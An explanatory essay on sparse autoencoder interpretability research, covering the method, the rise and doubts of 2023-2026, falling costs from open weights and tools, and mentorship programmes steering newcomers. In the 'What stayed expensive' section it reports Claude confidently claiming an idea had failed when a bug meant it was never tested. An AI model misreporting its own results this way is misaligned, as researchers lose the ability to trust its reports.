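# Open tools, easy entry and crowding in sparse autoencoder research

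## What are sparse autoencoders, and what would it mean for research on them to be crowded?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained to rebuild the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, from a few entries in a large learned dictionary. Ideally each entry stands for something a person can recognise, such as a landmark, a punctuation habit or a kind of computer code. SAEs belong to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out how the internal parts of neural networks produce their outputs. They became one of the field's main tools after 2023. By early 2025, some of the people who had built them suspected that the field had devoted too much effort to them.

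### Activations and the trouble with neurons

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model represents the token as a list of numbers called activations. Pythia-70M, a small open model, has 512 numbers per token in its residual stream, the running total that each layer reads from and adds to. The model learns to produce these numbers in training, but they have no labels, so anyone who wants to know what the model is computing has to work out what they represent.

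Individual neurons, the hidden units in a model's layers, are often hard to interpret because they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The leading explanation for such mixed neurons was superposition, the idea that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons. A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 mutually perpendicular directions, but for far more that are nearly perpendicular. If each concept occurs rarely, a model can give every concept its own direction and tolerate some interference when two of them occur together. A neuron then responds to unrelated concepts because it takes part in many directions, even though each direction has only one meaning.

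Researchers now dispute that explanation. In October 2026 Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argued that the classic evidence for superposition had been misread, and estimated that roughly 90 per cent of neurons in one open model have one main function, counting positive and negative activations separately. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. One of their neurons is active both for a password-cracking tool, John the Ripper, and for the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it adds the token "John". They found a neuron contributing two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. But inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested 23 open models and found that larger models need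 a smaller share of their neurons on each token but a larger number of them, about twenty times as many in the largest Gemma 3 model as in the smallest. These results were not available in 2023, when superposition gave researchers a good reason to study directions instead of individual neurons.

### How an SAE finds directions

Write h for one activation vector, a list of d numbers. An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns h into a code z, a longer list of m numbers of which nearly all are zero, and the decoder uses z to build an approximation of h. In the notation of Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, the approximation is

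ĥ = b + Dz

where b is a fixed offset and D is the dictionary. Each of D's m columns is a direction in activation space, and the matching number in z gives the amount of that direction to add. A column together with its number in z is a latent (many papers write "feature" for the same thing). The encoder is usually one matrix multiplication followed by a step that sets negative results to zero. The dictionary is much larger than the vector it describes: Bricken and colleagues turned the activations of 512 neurons into 4,096 latents in their main run, and into as many as 131,072 in others.

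Training adjusts the encoder, D and b to make a loss as small as possible, averaged over a very large number of activations. The standard loss has two terms:

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₘ|)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real activation and the rebuilt one. The second term is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total size of the numbers in the code. The researcher chooses λ, which sets the weight of the penalty relative to the error.

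A toy example shows what each term does. Let h be (1.2, 1.6), let b be zero, and let the dictionary hold three directions: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Two codes rebuild h perfectly. One uses the first two latents, at strengths 1.2 and 1.6, and the other uses only the third, at strength 2. The first term, the reconstruction error, is zero for both. With λ at 0.1, the second term is 0.28 for the two-latent code and 0.20 for the one-latent code, so training pushes the encoder towards the single latent. If the third direction happens to be the model's direction for a particular bridge, the code now represents h as that bridge at strength 2, whereas the two numbers in the raw activation meant nothing on their own.

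The penalty also makes the code slightly understate how strongly the concept is present. Lowering the third latent from 2 to 1.95 adds 0.0025 to the error but takes 0.005 off the penalty, so the total falls. The understatement grows with λ, and when λ is 4 or above, the code with the lowest total in this example is all zeros and the SAE rebuilds nothing. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the same trade-off at full scale, where a high penalty loses information and a low one leaves codes too dense to read. The penalty can also shrink without the code becoming any sparser, because doubling the length of a column halves the number needed in z. To prevent this, researchers either fix the length of the columns or multiply it into the penalty.

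Much of the later technical literature modifies this recipe. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) dropped the penalty and kept only the k largest numbers in each code, a design called TopK. This lets the researcher set the number of active latents directly and removes the penalty's pull towards zero. They also changed how training starts and added a small extra loss term to reduce the number of dead latents, which are entries that stop activating. Without such measures they saw up to 90 per cent of latents die, but in their largest SAE only 7 per cent were dead.

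A low loss does not guarantee a useful dictionary. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide dictionary could give every activation its own column and reconstruct everything perfectly with one active latent, and nobody would learn anything from it. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single number that measures whether an SAE is working and found none that satisfied them. This matters for judging the many later papers, because a project can improve both terms of the loss without showing that anyone understands the model better.

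### Reading latents and testing them

An SAE's latents are numbered but not named, so researchers find out what a latent stands for by looking at the texts that activate it most. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, found that latent 556 in one of their dictionaries was active almost only on apostrophes. When they removed it from the model's activations, the prediction that fell most was "s", the letter that follows the apostrophe in "let's". Other latents covered the apostrophes in "I'll" and "don't".

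A dashboard puts this kind of evidence on one web page, with the latent's top texts, its effects on the model's output and a suggested label. Bricken and colleagues published an early version covering 90 dictionaries. The labels usually come from another language model, which reads some of the activating texts, writes a description, and then uses it to predict how active the latent will be on other texts. The label's score measures how well these predictions match the latent's actual activity. Scores vary a good deal. Among the first five latents in one of Cunningham and colleagues' dictionaries, a label about the letter W scored 0.55, and one about "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11. A high score can also be misleading. Gao and colleagues cite a latent that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", yet a label covering every "stop" scored well. A dashboard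 is therefore useful for quickly forming a guess about a latent, but the guess still needs testing.

The main alternative to an SAE for many practical purposes is a linear probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to detect one property, using labelled examples. The main attraction of SAEs for exploring a model is that researchers don't have to choose the property in advance, as they do with a probe. To compare the two fairly, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind chose a downstream task, meaning one whose success can be defined without mentioning interpretability. The task was to detect harmful requests, including ones disguised in unfamiliar ways, and the linear probes performed better.

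### The course of the wave

Two papers started this line of research within weeks of each other in autumn 2023. Cunningham and colleagues, several of them working through the research group EleutherAI or the mentorship programme MATS, posted theirs in September, and Bricken and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic followed on 4 October. Both papers studied small models. In May 2024 Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, using dictionaries of up to 34 million latents, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. Anthropic also put *Golden Gate Claude*, a version of the model with its Golden Gate Bridge latent turned up, online for 24 hours. When a user asked how to spend ten dollars, it would recommend driving over the bridge and paying the toll. In June Gao and colleagues at OpenAI released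 a 16-million-latent SAE for GPT-4. Other groups then trained SAEs on open models and published the weights, university researchers took up the method, and by the end of the year Nanda (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders*, a talk at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, described SAEs as a big focus of recent work in the field. Doubts grew in 2025. In March the Google DeepMind team gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority after its own and others' negative results, and in December Nanda, in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, explained the team's wider move away from ambitious reverse-engineering. Some researchers thought the field had become too pessimistic, a view taken in *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*. Researchers kept publishing on SAEs. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) presented a new variant in June, and by October Lamsiyah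 and colleagues were able to survey 138 studies in language processing alone.

### Crowding and saturation

Complaints about a wave like this tend to confuse crowding with saturation. A line of research is crowded when many researchers are working on closely similar questions at the same time, which an observer can estimate by counting papers and checking how much they overlap. It is saturated when the marginal return is low, meaning that one more competent project would add little to knowledge. Neither the number of researchers nor the average return measures saturation. If the first ten projects made large discoveries, the average can stay high even when an eleventh isn't worth funding.

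The job of labelling latents can be crowded without being saturated, or the reverse. Suppose fifty teams get access to a dictionary of 16 million latents and all label the same thousand. The work is crowded, and forty-nine of the teams have mostly wasted their time, but a fifty-first team that picks a different thousand will find new things at once. Now suppose one careful student labels every entry in a dictionary of 1,024 latents, twice the width of Pythia-70M's residual stream. A second pass would add very little, so the job is saturated even though nobody else has ever worked on it.

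The fifty-first team could also join the others on the first thousand, but then its paper will add almost nothing. So a well-chosen project can have high returns even when the typical new paper has low ones. Something similar happened at the very start, in autumn 2023, when two teams were doing nearly the same work even though almost every question about SAEs was still open.

In their 2025 assessment, Smith and colleagues speculated that the field was "over-invested" in SAEs, but they still considered future SAE work valuable, provided that it focused less on small gains in reconstruction and sparsity and more on why SAEs fall short on downstream tasks. Their example of encouraging progress was the Matryoshka SAE. They described it as a fairly incremental change to the loss, yet it had made substantial headway against absorption, a fault in which a specialised latent takes over cases that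 a more general one should cover.

The volume of SAE papers can be read in two ways. On the exhaustion reading, the method has already produced most of what it can, and researchers publish small results because those are what remain. The disappointing comparisons with linear probes fit this reading. The revived interest in neurons also fits it, though in a different way. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that neurons are as sparse a basis as SAEs. If that is right, part of the original reason for training SAEs no longer holds, even if SAEs might still lead to other discoveries. On the easy-entry reading, published weights, software libraries, dashboards and mentorship made a first SAE project so easy that newcomers would have produced many similar papers whether or not larger discoveries remained.

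Both readings predict the same large number of papers, and both could be partly right, but they have different implications for funders. If the line of research is exhausted, the money should go elsewhere. If it was only easy to join, the harder SAE questions may still be worth experienced researchers' time, and a funder should consider which question a project addresses before considering how many others have SAE in the title.

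## What did a first SAE project cost before and after the open releases?

To produce a first result, newcomers to SAEs need computing power to train or run the networks, enough engineering skill to make the code work, and time to inspect latents and learn what is worth trying. The open releases of 2024 reduced all of these requirements, but by very different amounts. Computing had always been cheap for small models, where the main obstacle was know-how. For models with billions of parameters, released weights spared newcomers an expense that few could have afforded.

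### Know-how in late 2023

The papers of autumn 2023 described how to train an SAE, but following them did not guarantee a good dictionary. Neel Nanda repeated Anthropic's experiment on another one-layer model in *Open source replication and commentary* (2023), and shared the weights, a tutorial notebook and some "scrappy" training code. About 60 per cent of the SAE's latents were active on fewer than one token in 10,000 and seemed to mean nothing. In the Anthropic dictionary that Nanda used for comparison, about 11 per cent were dead or nearly so. Nanda thought the replication's simpler method of restarting dead latents might explain the gap. Nearly all the useless latents had encoder weights pointing in the same direction, so Nanda trained another SAE that could not use that direction, but it developed a new cluster of useless latents pointing in a different one.

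Researchers shared the missing knowledge in blog posts. In *My best guess at the important tricks for training 1L SAEs*, Arthur Conmy ranked five parts of the training method by importance. Dictionary width came first, followed by resampling, which gives dead latents fresh weights so that they can start learning again. Third was lowering the learning rate (the size of each training adjustment) and then raising it again, both at the start of training and after each resampling. Newcomers who had read only the published papers would not have known to try this, because Anthropic's paper left it out.

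### Bloom's SAEs for GPT-2 small

In February 2024, Joseph Bloom released twelve pretrained SAEs, one for each layer of GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI model that interpretability researchers had already studied heavily (*Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*). Each SAE turns 768 activations into a code with 24,576 entries. Bloom also published the training code, thousands of dashboards and a short list of starter projects.

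The computing was cheap, according to Bloom's figures. An earlier SAE with about 50,000 latents, trained on a billion tokens, had taken 20 hours and about $10 on a single A6000 graphics processor (GPU). The new ones used 300 million tokens and took about three hours each. At the same 50 cents an hour, they cost about $1.50 each and $18 for the whole set.

Choosing the right settings was harder. A strong sparsity penalty kills latents, while a weak one produces dense latents, which are active on more than 1% of tokens and usually can't be interpreted. Bloom called avoiding both problems "a bit of an art form". Bloom's explanation for the faster training was partly wrong. Bloom had credited ghost gradients, an extra loss term that revives dead latents, but a reader found a bug in the code the day after the post appeared. Further tests showed that the smaller dictionary explained much of the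 drop in dead latents.

Another researcher then tried to reproduce Bloom's reconstruction figures on two layers and got much worse results. They compared datasets, padding and offsets in the comments until a third researcher, Logan Riggs, found the cause. Bloom had trained and tested the SAEs on passages of 128 tokens, and reconstruction deteriorated quickly on anything longer. Anyone who ran the downloaded weights on long documents would have got poor results without any warning, so people who use published weights instead of training their own SAEs still need to know how those SAEs were trained.

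Training on small models soon took even less GPU time. *Training a sparse autoencoder in less than 30 minutes*, a post from August 2024, describes a GPT-2 small SAE that trained in 26 minutes on a 16-gigabyte GPU, instead of the usual three to four hours. It trained faster because it used a faster SAE design and read stored activations instead of running the language model again. The 26 minutes don't include producing those activations, but the post's author put activations for 678 million tokens online.

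### Gemma Scope and the cost of larger models

Training SAEs across the layers of larger models took a great deal of computing and storage. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) released SAEs for Google's open Gemma 2 models, covering every layer of the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions and a few layers of the 27-billion version. The main release contains more than 400 SAEs, or over 2,000 counting versions with different sparsity. The team used more than 20 per cent of the computing used to train GPT-3, and saved about 20 pebibytes (about 22,500 terabytes) of activations to disk.

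DeepMind used its own machines, so its costs are unknown, but commercial prices suggest how much the release saved everyone else. According to the August 2024 post, Amazon's storage cost about $0.79 per terabyte per day. At that rate, 20 pebibytes would cost about $18,000 a day, or more than half a million dollars a month. A newcomer could avoid storing the activations by regenerating them for every run, but Lieberum and colleagues calculated that this would normally cost much more.

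Training a single SAE on a larger model was never that expensive. In *How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?*, chanind-goodfire timed SAE training on the smaller Gemma 2 model in 2026, using one H100, a high-end GPU. With 262,144 latents, each step of 4,096 tokens took 0.13 to 0.18 seconds, depending on the numerical precision. At that speed, a run of 500 million tokens takes four to six hours and costs less than $20 if an H100 rents for $3 an hour. Most Gemma Scope SAEs were trained on 8 billion tokens, which would take 69 to 97 hours and cost $200 to $300. A suite of 400 such SAEs would cost roughly $80,000 to $120,000, before any failed runs. This estimate is crude, because many of the released SAEs have fewer latents and many were trained on the 9-billion-parameter model, which is more expensive to run.

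A newcomer studying one layer could therefore have paid for an SAE out of a modest grant. But tracing a computation through the model takes SAEs at every layer, which Lieberum and colleagues gave as their reason for building a complete suite. The free weights helped such projects most.

The second release, Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (December 2025), was larger still and covers all sizes of the newer Gemma 3 family, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Producing it involved storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than a trillion parameters. The team released it even though, as *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* acknowledges, it had by then made basic SAE research a lower priority. The same post recommends particular SAEs for particular jobs, such as dictionaries of about 262,000 latents, with 30 to 60 active per token, for finding latents connected with a behaviour. Advice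 like this saves users time as well as money, since they would otherwise have to test several of the hundreds of files.

DeepMind's own resources were limited too. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) explain in *Gemma Scope 2* that, for tools spanning several layers, the computing a naive design needs grows with the square of the number of layers. They trained cross-layer transcoders, relatives of SAEs that imitate the computation of many layers at once, only for the two smallest models. But storage may matter less in future. Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov found in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* that an SAE can train repeatedly on a much smaller store of activations with no loss of quality, once the store is varied enough.

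### A small project, step by step

SAELens, a free software library by Bloom, Curt Tigges, Anthony Duong and David Chanin, removed most of the difficulty of running released weights. Suppose a newcomer wants to know which latents in GPT-2 small respond to Paris, and how the model's writing changes when one of them is turned up. The steps below combine the library's documentation, Decode Research's *SAELens*, with sample code from Nous Research's *Saelens*, an instruction file for AI agents.

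1. Load. The user installs the library with one command, loads GPT-2 small, and loads a pretrained SAE by giving the name of the release and the layer. Bloom's SAE for layer 8 will do.
2. Encode. The user runs "The capital of France is Paris" through the model and saves the 768 activations for each token at that layer. The encoder turns them into 24,576 numbers, of which about 65 are above zero on an average token. Decoding these numbers and comparing the result with the original activations shows how much the SAE has lost.
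3. Find latents. The user lists the five most active latents at each token and tries them on other sentences. A latent for Paris should be active on "Paris is beautiful in spring" and inactive on "I love chocolate cake". The user can also calculate how far each latent raises the model's score for "Paris" as the next word, by multiplying its activity by the effect of its column on that score.
4. Intervene. While the model writes fifty new tokens, the user adds a multiple of the latent's column, say five times, to the activations at layer 8. The user then compares the text with what the model writes when left alone.

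A competent programmer could do all this in an afternoon. Training a new SAE still takes more judgement. The library provides working training code, but users have to choose good values for the settings listed in Decode Research's *Training SAEs*, including the learning rate, passage length, dictionary width and sparsity penalty.

Inspecting latents used to be the slow part of the project. Bloom's twelve dictionaries have 294,912 entries in total, and each entry needs its own dashboard. Lin and Bloom (2024), in *Announcing Neuronpedia*, described producing and storing dashboards as an obstacle even for a model as small as GPT-2. By March 2024, their website, Neuronpedia, hosted more than 600,000 dashboards and let users test latents on their own sentences. A year later, Lin (2025), in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*, counted more than 60 million latents and similar entries from 11 models,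 with over 50 million written explanations, all free to download.

The Paris project no longer needs any code. According to Neuronpedia's *Introduction*, visitors can search latents, test them and use them to steer a model "with no setup and no GPU". A student with a web browser can search for "Paris", read the texts that most activate each matching latent, test contrasting sentences and turn one of the latents up.

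Labelling also became much cheaper. In 2024 the research group EleutherAI estimated that labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 latents with its software would cost $1,300 using Llama 3.1, an open model, or $8,500 using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 using earlier methods. At those rates, labelling one of Bloom's dictionaries would cost about $21 with Llama, down from nearly $3,300 with the earlier methods.

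By 2026 a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs programs, could write most of the code. In March 2025 Lin had added files to Neuronpedia's code to give agents the background they need to extend the site. Nous Research's file goes further, with instructions for loading, training and steering with SAELens, checklists, and fixes for common faults. It turns part of Bloom's art into a table of targets: between 50 and 200 active latents per token, fewer than 5 per cent dead, and more than 90 per cent of the variation in the activations explained.

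The targets are a useful start, but an agent that treated them as rules would make mistakes. Seven of Bloom's twelve SAEs have fewer than 50 active latents per token, and up to a fifth of the latents in the earliest layers are dead, yet the same instruction file uses one of Bloom's SAEs as its standard example. Early layers may need fewer active latents per token, and judging whether a low number is a fault takes some experience.

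### The same project at three dates

Suppose a newcomer knows Python and has used language models but has never trained an SAE. They want to find latents related to capital cities in one middle layer of GPT-2 small. They read fifty dashboards, test the five best candidates by turning them up and down, compare them with a linear probe, and run some checks that the results aren't accidental.

The computing figures use Bloom's rate of 50 cents per GPU-hour. In late 2023 the newcomer makes five 20-hour training runs, because the first few go wrong. At the later dates the newcomer uses a pretrained SAE, which takes ten GPU-hours, and in 2026 also spends $20 on a coding agent.

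The hours of work are assumptions. In 2023, the newcomer spends three weeks writing and debugging training code and a week building dashboards. Reading a dashboard takes about ten minutes at each date compared. The agent is assumed to save some time on baselines and checks, but none on reading dashboards or choosing a question.

| | Late 2023 | Late 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing and agent | $50 | $5 | $25 |
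| Engineering | 120 hours | 16 hours | 4 hours |
| Inspecting latents | 48 hours | 8 hours | 8 hours |
| Learning what to try | 40 hours | 20 hours | 20 hours |
| Baselines and causal tests | 40 hours | 40 hours | 24 hours |
| Total work | 248 hours | 84 hours | 56 hours |

If the newcomer's time is valued at $25 an hour, the project costs about $6,250 in late 2023, $2,100 in late 2024 and $1,425 in 2026. Computing makes up less than 1 per cent of the 2023 total, and would still be below 3 per cent if the estimate of hours for that year were three times too high. A grant for GPU time would have helped this newcomer little in 2023, but a week working beside someone who had already trained a good SAE might have saved most of the engineering time.

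On these assumptions, most of the saving had arrived by late 2024, before coding agents could do much of the work. Published weights and SAELens account for 104 of the 164 hours saved by then, and dashboards for another 40. Baselines and causal tests rose from 16 per cent of the working time in 2023 to 48 per cent in 2024, only because the rest of the project shrank. A newcomer in a hurry can therefore save a larger share of the time by skipping them.

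For a project that follows a computation through every layer of a larger model, computing alone could have cost tens of thousands of dollars without Gemma Scope, and the newcomer would probably have chosen another project.

### What stayed expensive

The cost of getting a result has fallen much more than the cost of checking one. *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* describes how a researcher left the AI model Claude running overnight in early 2026 on a synthetic benchmark, a set of artificial activations whose true directions are known. Each experiment took about 20 minutes on one GPU, or about $1 at $3 an hour. By morning, Claude had raised the SAE's score for detecting the true directions from 0.88 to 0.95. After some hints from the researcher, the score reached 0.97 within another day, matching a linear probe.

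The researcher then tried to confirm the improvements on real language models, but the results were inconclusive. The standard measures were noisy and often gave conflicting results, so a fair test needed several training runs at several levels of sparsity. Evaluating one change properly could easily cost more than $1,000, about a thousand times as much as trying the idea out. Claude also needed supervision. In one experiment, a bug kept the code from testing the idea at all, but Claude confidently reported that the idea had failed.

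Newcomers who run only a standard benchmark can also miss large differences between SAEs. chanind-goodfire trained twelve SAEs that varied 16-fold in width and eightfold in training data. Their scores on a common probing benchmark, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, fell within 0.017 of each other, a smaller difference than the benchmark can reliably detect. But the ratio of their error on unusually large activations, which were left out of training, to their error on ordinary tokens varied 690-fold.

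Cheap labels bring a similar risk. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that an SAE can score well on a model that has learned nothing. The obvious control is to train a second SAE on a copy of the model with random weights and compare the two. People reading the latents may notice differences that the scores don't reflect. A commenter on *Announcing Neuronpedia* points out that when Anthropic ran this control, many of the latents responded only to single tokens. For GPT-2 small, the extra SAE would cost a couple of dollars, but a newcomer has to know that it is needed.

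Causal tests take more preparation. If turning up a latent for Paris produces more sentences about Paris, the latent has an effect, but the model may normally use some other direction to represent the city. Nobody has a list of the model's true directions to check against. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) proposed comparing an SAE with a dictionary built under supervision by someone who already knows which concepts matter for the task. The supervised dictionary is a much better standard of comparison, but a website of dashboards can't supply it, and someone has to build a new one for each task.

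Even expert advice may not make it much easier to choose a question. Lieberum and colleagues published a list of open problems with the first Gemma Scope, including a group on improving SAEs themselves. One problem in that group was how far researchers could reduce an SAE's numerical precision without harming it, a question chanind-goodfire took up in 2026. By the second release, McDougall and colleagues were "less excited" about new SAE designs and had dropped that group from their list. They had added a question about how SAEs compare with simple baselines on downstream tasks. A newcomer who picked a project from the dropped group in 2024 could have finished it with free tools in a few weeks, but sixteen months later the people who had suggested it were more interested in other questions.

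## How did mentorship programmes and tutorials steer newcomers towards SAEs?

Free weights and software made SAE projects easy to start, but newcomers to interpretability had other easy projects to choose from, and many had help choosing. Between late 2023 and early 2025, a beginner could learn about SAEs from a free course, practise using them while competing for a place in a mentorship programme, and then write an SAE paper with a mentor who was also working on them.

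### From tutorial to paper

ARENA, a training course in AI safety engineering, includes a week on mechanistic interpretability. Callum McDougall wrote SAE exercises for the course and released them publicly after talking to Nanda and others at the mentorship programme MATS. By October 2024, his *Intro to Superposition and Sparse Autoencoders* covered nearly everything in the Paris project described earlier. Learners load pretrained SAEs with SAELens, search Neuronpedia, rebuild the parts of a dashboard and then train their own SAEs. The exercises run in a browser, and learners can copy the solutions as working code instead of doing them. Other courses reuse ARENA's material. *Widening AI Safety's talent pipeline* describes one held on Saturdays in Sydney and Melbourne in 2025, which 19 of its 21 participants finished.

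In September 2025, Nanda advised beginners to spend no more than a month on the basics and then learn by doing research. Nanda named four essential techniques: using SAEs, training linear probes, reading the texts that most activate a neuron or latent, and activation patching, which means copying activations from one run of a model into another to see what changes. In Nanda's view, beginners needed to know how to use an SAE but not how to train one. After learning the basics, they were to spend a few weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each, then move on to longer ones.

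Many then applied for a mentor. MATS places newcomers with experienced AI safety researchers for about ten weeks of full-time work, mostly in Berkeley. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, by Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, describes the process for Nanda's group. Nanda asked applicants to spend about ten hours on a small open problem, and accepted thirty for online training that began on 20 November 2023. The training included lectures on SAEs and a reading group on Bricken and colleagues' paper. The trainees then worked in pairs on a two-week research sprint, and ten of them went on to Berkeley in January. They continued their sprint projects there, so some had settled on a topic within weeks of their first lecture on SAEs.

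The Berkeley phase ended in mid-March, and trainees could apply for a four-month extension to finish their papers. The extension included the deadlines for the NeurIPS conference (22 May) and a workshop on mechanistic interpretability (29 May). A trainee could go from the first day of training to a workshop submission in just over six months. MATS reported that about three-quarters of the 36 people in the extension published their results in some form, and about 57 per cent had a peer-reviewed paper. These figures are uncertain because the two surveys behind the report had only 16 and 18 replies.

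Some participants in later rounds also published work that began in the sprint. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* (Caples, Nainani and colleagues, 2025) continued a project from the following winter's sprint, with McDougall as a co-author. In the summer 2025 round, Nanda helped eight to ten people who had not won a place in the main programme write papers based on their sprints.

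### Why SAE projects fitted the timetable

A trainee with two weeks to impress a mentor needs a project that gives results quickly. Nanda considers mechanistic interpretability unusually easy to learn alone because it has plenty of teaching material, needs little computing power and gives fast feedback. SAEs had all of these advantages by 2024, and with released weights a trainee could test a guess about a latent in minutes.

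The results were also easy to present. MATS trainees end the programme with a ten-minute talk, and a latent that responds to Star Wars, one of Bloom's examples from GPT-2 small, needs little explanation. Interpretability trainees told MATS that the available tools, the tutorials and Nanda's training phase had helped them. This is their impression, but it is consistent with the estimates in the previous section.

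Mentors had their own reasons to like SAE projects. In April 2024, Google DeepMind's *[Full Post] Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* included work by Nanda and Arthur Conmy, who were both mentoring such projects. They used SAEs to break down steering vectors, which are directions that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. One latent for anger worked better than an existing anger vector, but their results for weddings were mixed. Mentors who had just done such work could spot a faulty experiment in a short meeting. Time mattered to them, since 95 per cent of the MATS mentors surveyed in winter 2023–24 said that taking another trainee would slow their own projects. The median trainee reported about two hours of contact with a mentor each week.

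The main thing beginners lack is research taste, the judgement to tell a promising question from a dull one. It takes years to develop because a researcher may wait months to find out whether an idea was good. Nanda therefore advised beginners to start with a question from a mentor or an incremental extension to an existing paper. SAE papers were easy to extend because a beginner could apply the same method to another model or dataset, or change one term in the loss.

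Nanda meant these early projects as practice and told beginners not to worry about novelty yet. Later, they were to avoid passing fashions, and Nanda gave incremental SAE research as an example. But Nanda also told beginners that people overestimate the standard needed for a preprint or workshop paper, and encouraged them to write up anything interesting they had learned. So an exercise chosen because it was easy could end up in the literature.

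Bloom's post announcing the GPT-2 SAEs offered three starter projects:

- Co-occurrence. The user runs many texts through the model and records which latents are active together. The sparsity penalty discourages this, so pairs that keep appearing together may be doing something useful for reconstruction.
- Redundancy between layers. Bloom's twelve dictionaries are likely to contain many near-copies, and the user looks for an automatic way to find latents in neighbouring layers that track the same thing.
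- Misleading dashboards. The texts that activate a latent most may be unlike those that activate it weakly. The user looks for latents where this gives the wrong idea, and for ways to detect such cases automatically.

None of these requires training an SAE. Bloom presented them as a way for people to find out whether they liked working with SAEs, but the third would also have helped other researchers, who were already relying on dashboards. At least 19 later posts on the same forum link to *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*. One of them, from December 2024, is about latent co-occurrence, although the link doesn't prove that the project began with Bloom's list.

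### How much of MATS was about SAEs?

MATS grew quickly between 2022 and 2026. Its first full-scale programme had 31 trainees and 7 mentors, according to MATS's *Summer 2022*. The winter 2023–24 round had 63 trainees, and MATS's *Summer 2026* lists 120 trainees and 100 mentors. According to MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, completed applications fell from 1,184 for summer 2024 to 878 for a later round, then rose to 2,210 for summer 2026.

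In summer 2023, before the first SAE papers came out, about a fifth of the final projects MATS reported involved mechanistic interpretability. In winter 2023–24 it featured in 37 per cent of the trainees' talks, and interpretability of any kind in 52 per cent. These figures don't count SAEs separately. The closest evidence is Nanda's statement in *MATS Applications* (2025) that SAE projects had been the predominant interest in earlier rounds. If all ten of Nanda's trainees in winter 2023–24 worked on SAEs, they made up about a sixth of the cohort. Other mentors' trainees may have raised that share. Lee Sharkey, who co-wrote Cunningham and colleagues' paper, also had trainees that winter.

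Rocket and colleagues estimated that technical AI safety had about 500 researchers in total, few enough for ten people to make a difference. They worried that supporting too many mentors with the same style of research could unintentionally change the make-up of the field. They judged that mechanistic interpretability had been over-represented, and planned to reduce its share in favour of evaluations, control and ways of overseeing more capable AI systems.

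It is hard to tell whether MATS created the interest in interpretability or admitted people who already had it. Rocket and colleagues noted that mechanistic interpretability was popular with applicants. A reader who worked in AI policy replied that a programme which picks its own mentors and trainees is partly responsible for what they want to study. Mentors' influence over individual projects supports this view. Most often they shaped a trainee's idea, but some assigned topics or offered a list.

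In the February 2025 call for applicants, Nanda moved reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, to the top of the list and reported being less excited about SAEs. Nanda would still supervise SAE projects, but preferred ones that tested whether latents stood for the right concepts or compared SAEs fairly with simpler methods. By 2026, Nanda's group at MATS was using whatever method suited the problem, including just reading a model's chain of thought, and Conmy's group was measuring interpretability techniques against baselines.

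The mentors who had brought newcomers to SAEs were soon directing them elsewhere, but teaching material changed more slowly. Seven months after the February call, Nanda's list of essential techniques still included using an SAE, reasonably, because researchers often need to compare SAEs with other methods. But people who learned only from tutorials would have seen many SAE exercises and might not have known that the mentors had changed their minds.

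Programmes outside MATS were also large enough to matter, although their figures are weaker evidence about SAEs. EleutherAI expected about 100 applications for its summer research programme and received more than 500. It accepted 142 people, of whom 99 were still active at the end, but its 12 projects covered a range of topics. The training programmes LASR Labs and Pivotal also include interpretability research. Far more people wanted to do supervised research than there were places, and those who were turned away could still use the free SAE tools.

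### Trainees as toolmakers

Some of those tools came out of the programmes. Bloom made the GPT-2 SAEs as a trainee in MATS's winter 2023–24 round, with Nanda and Conmy as mentors. The dashboards used software by McDougall, who also wrote the ARENA exercises in which learners rebuild a dashboard. Soon after the release, Neuronpedia's developer added thousands of latents from each layer to the site, and trainees in Bloom's cohort organised a Neuronpedia workshop. One member of the cohort later co-founded Decode Research, the organisation behind Neuronpedia.

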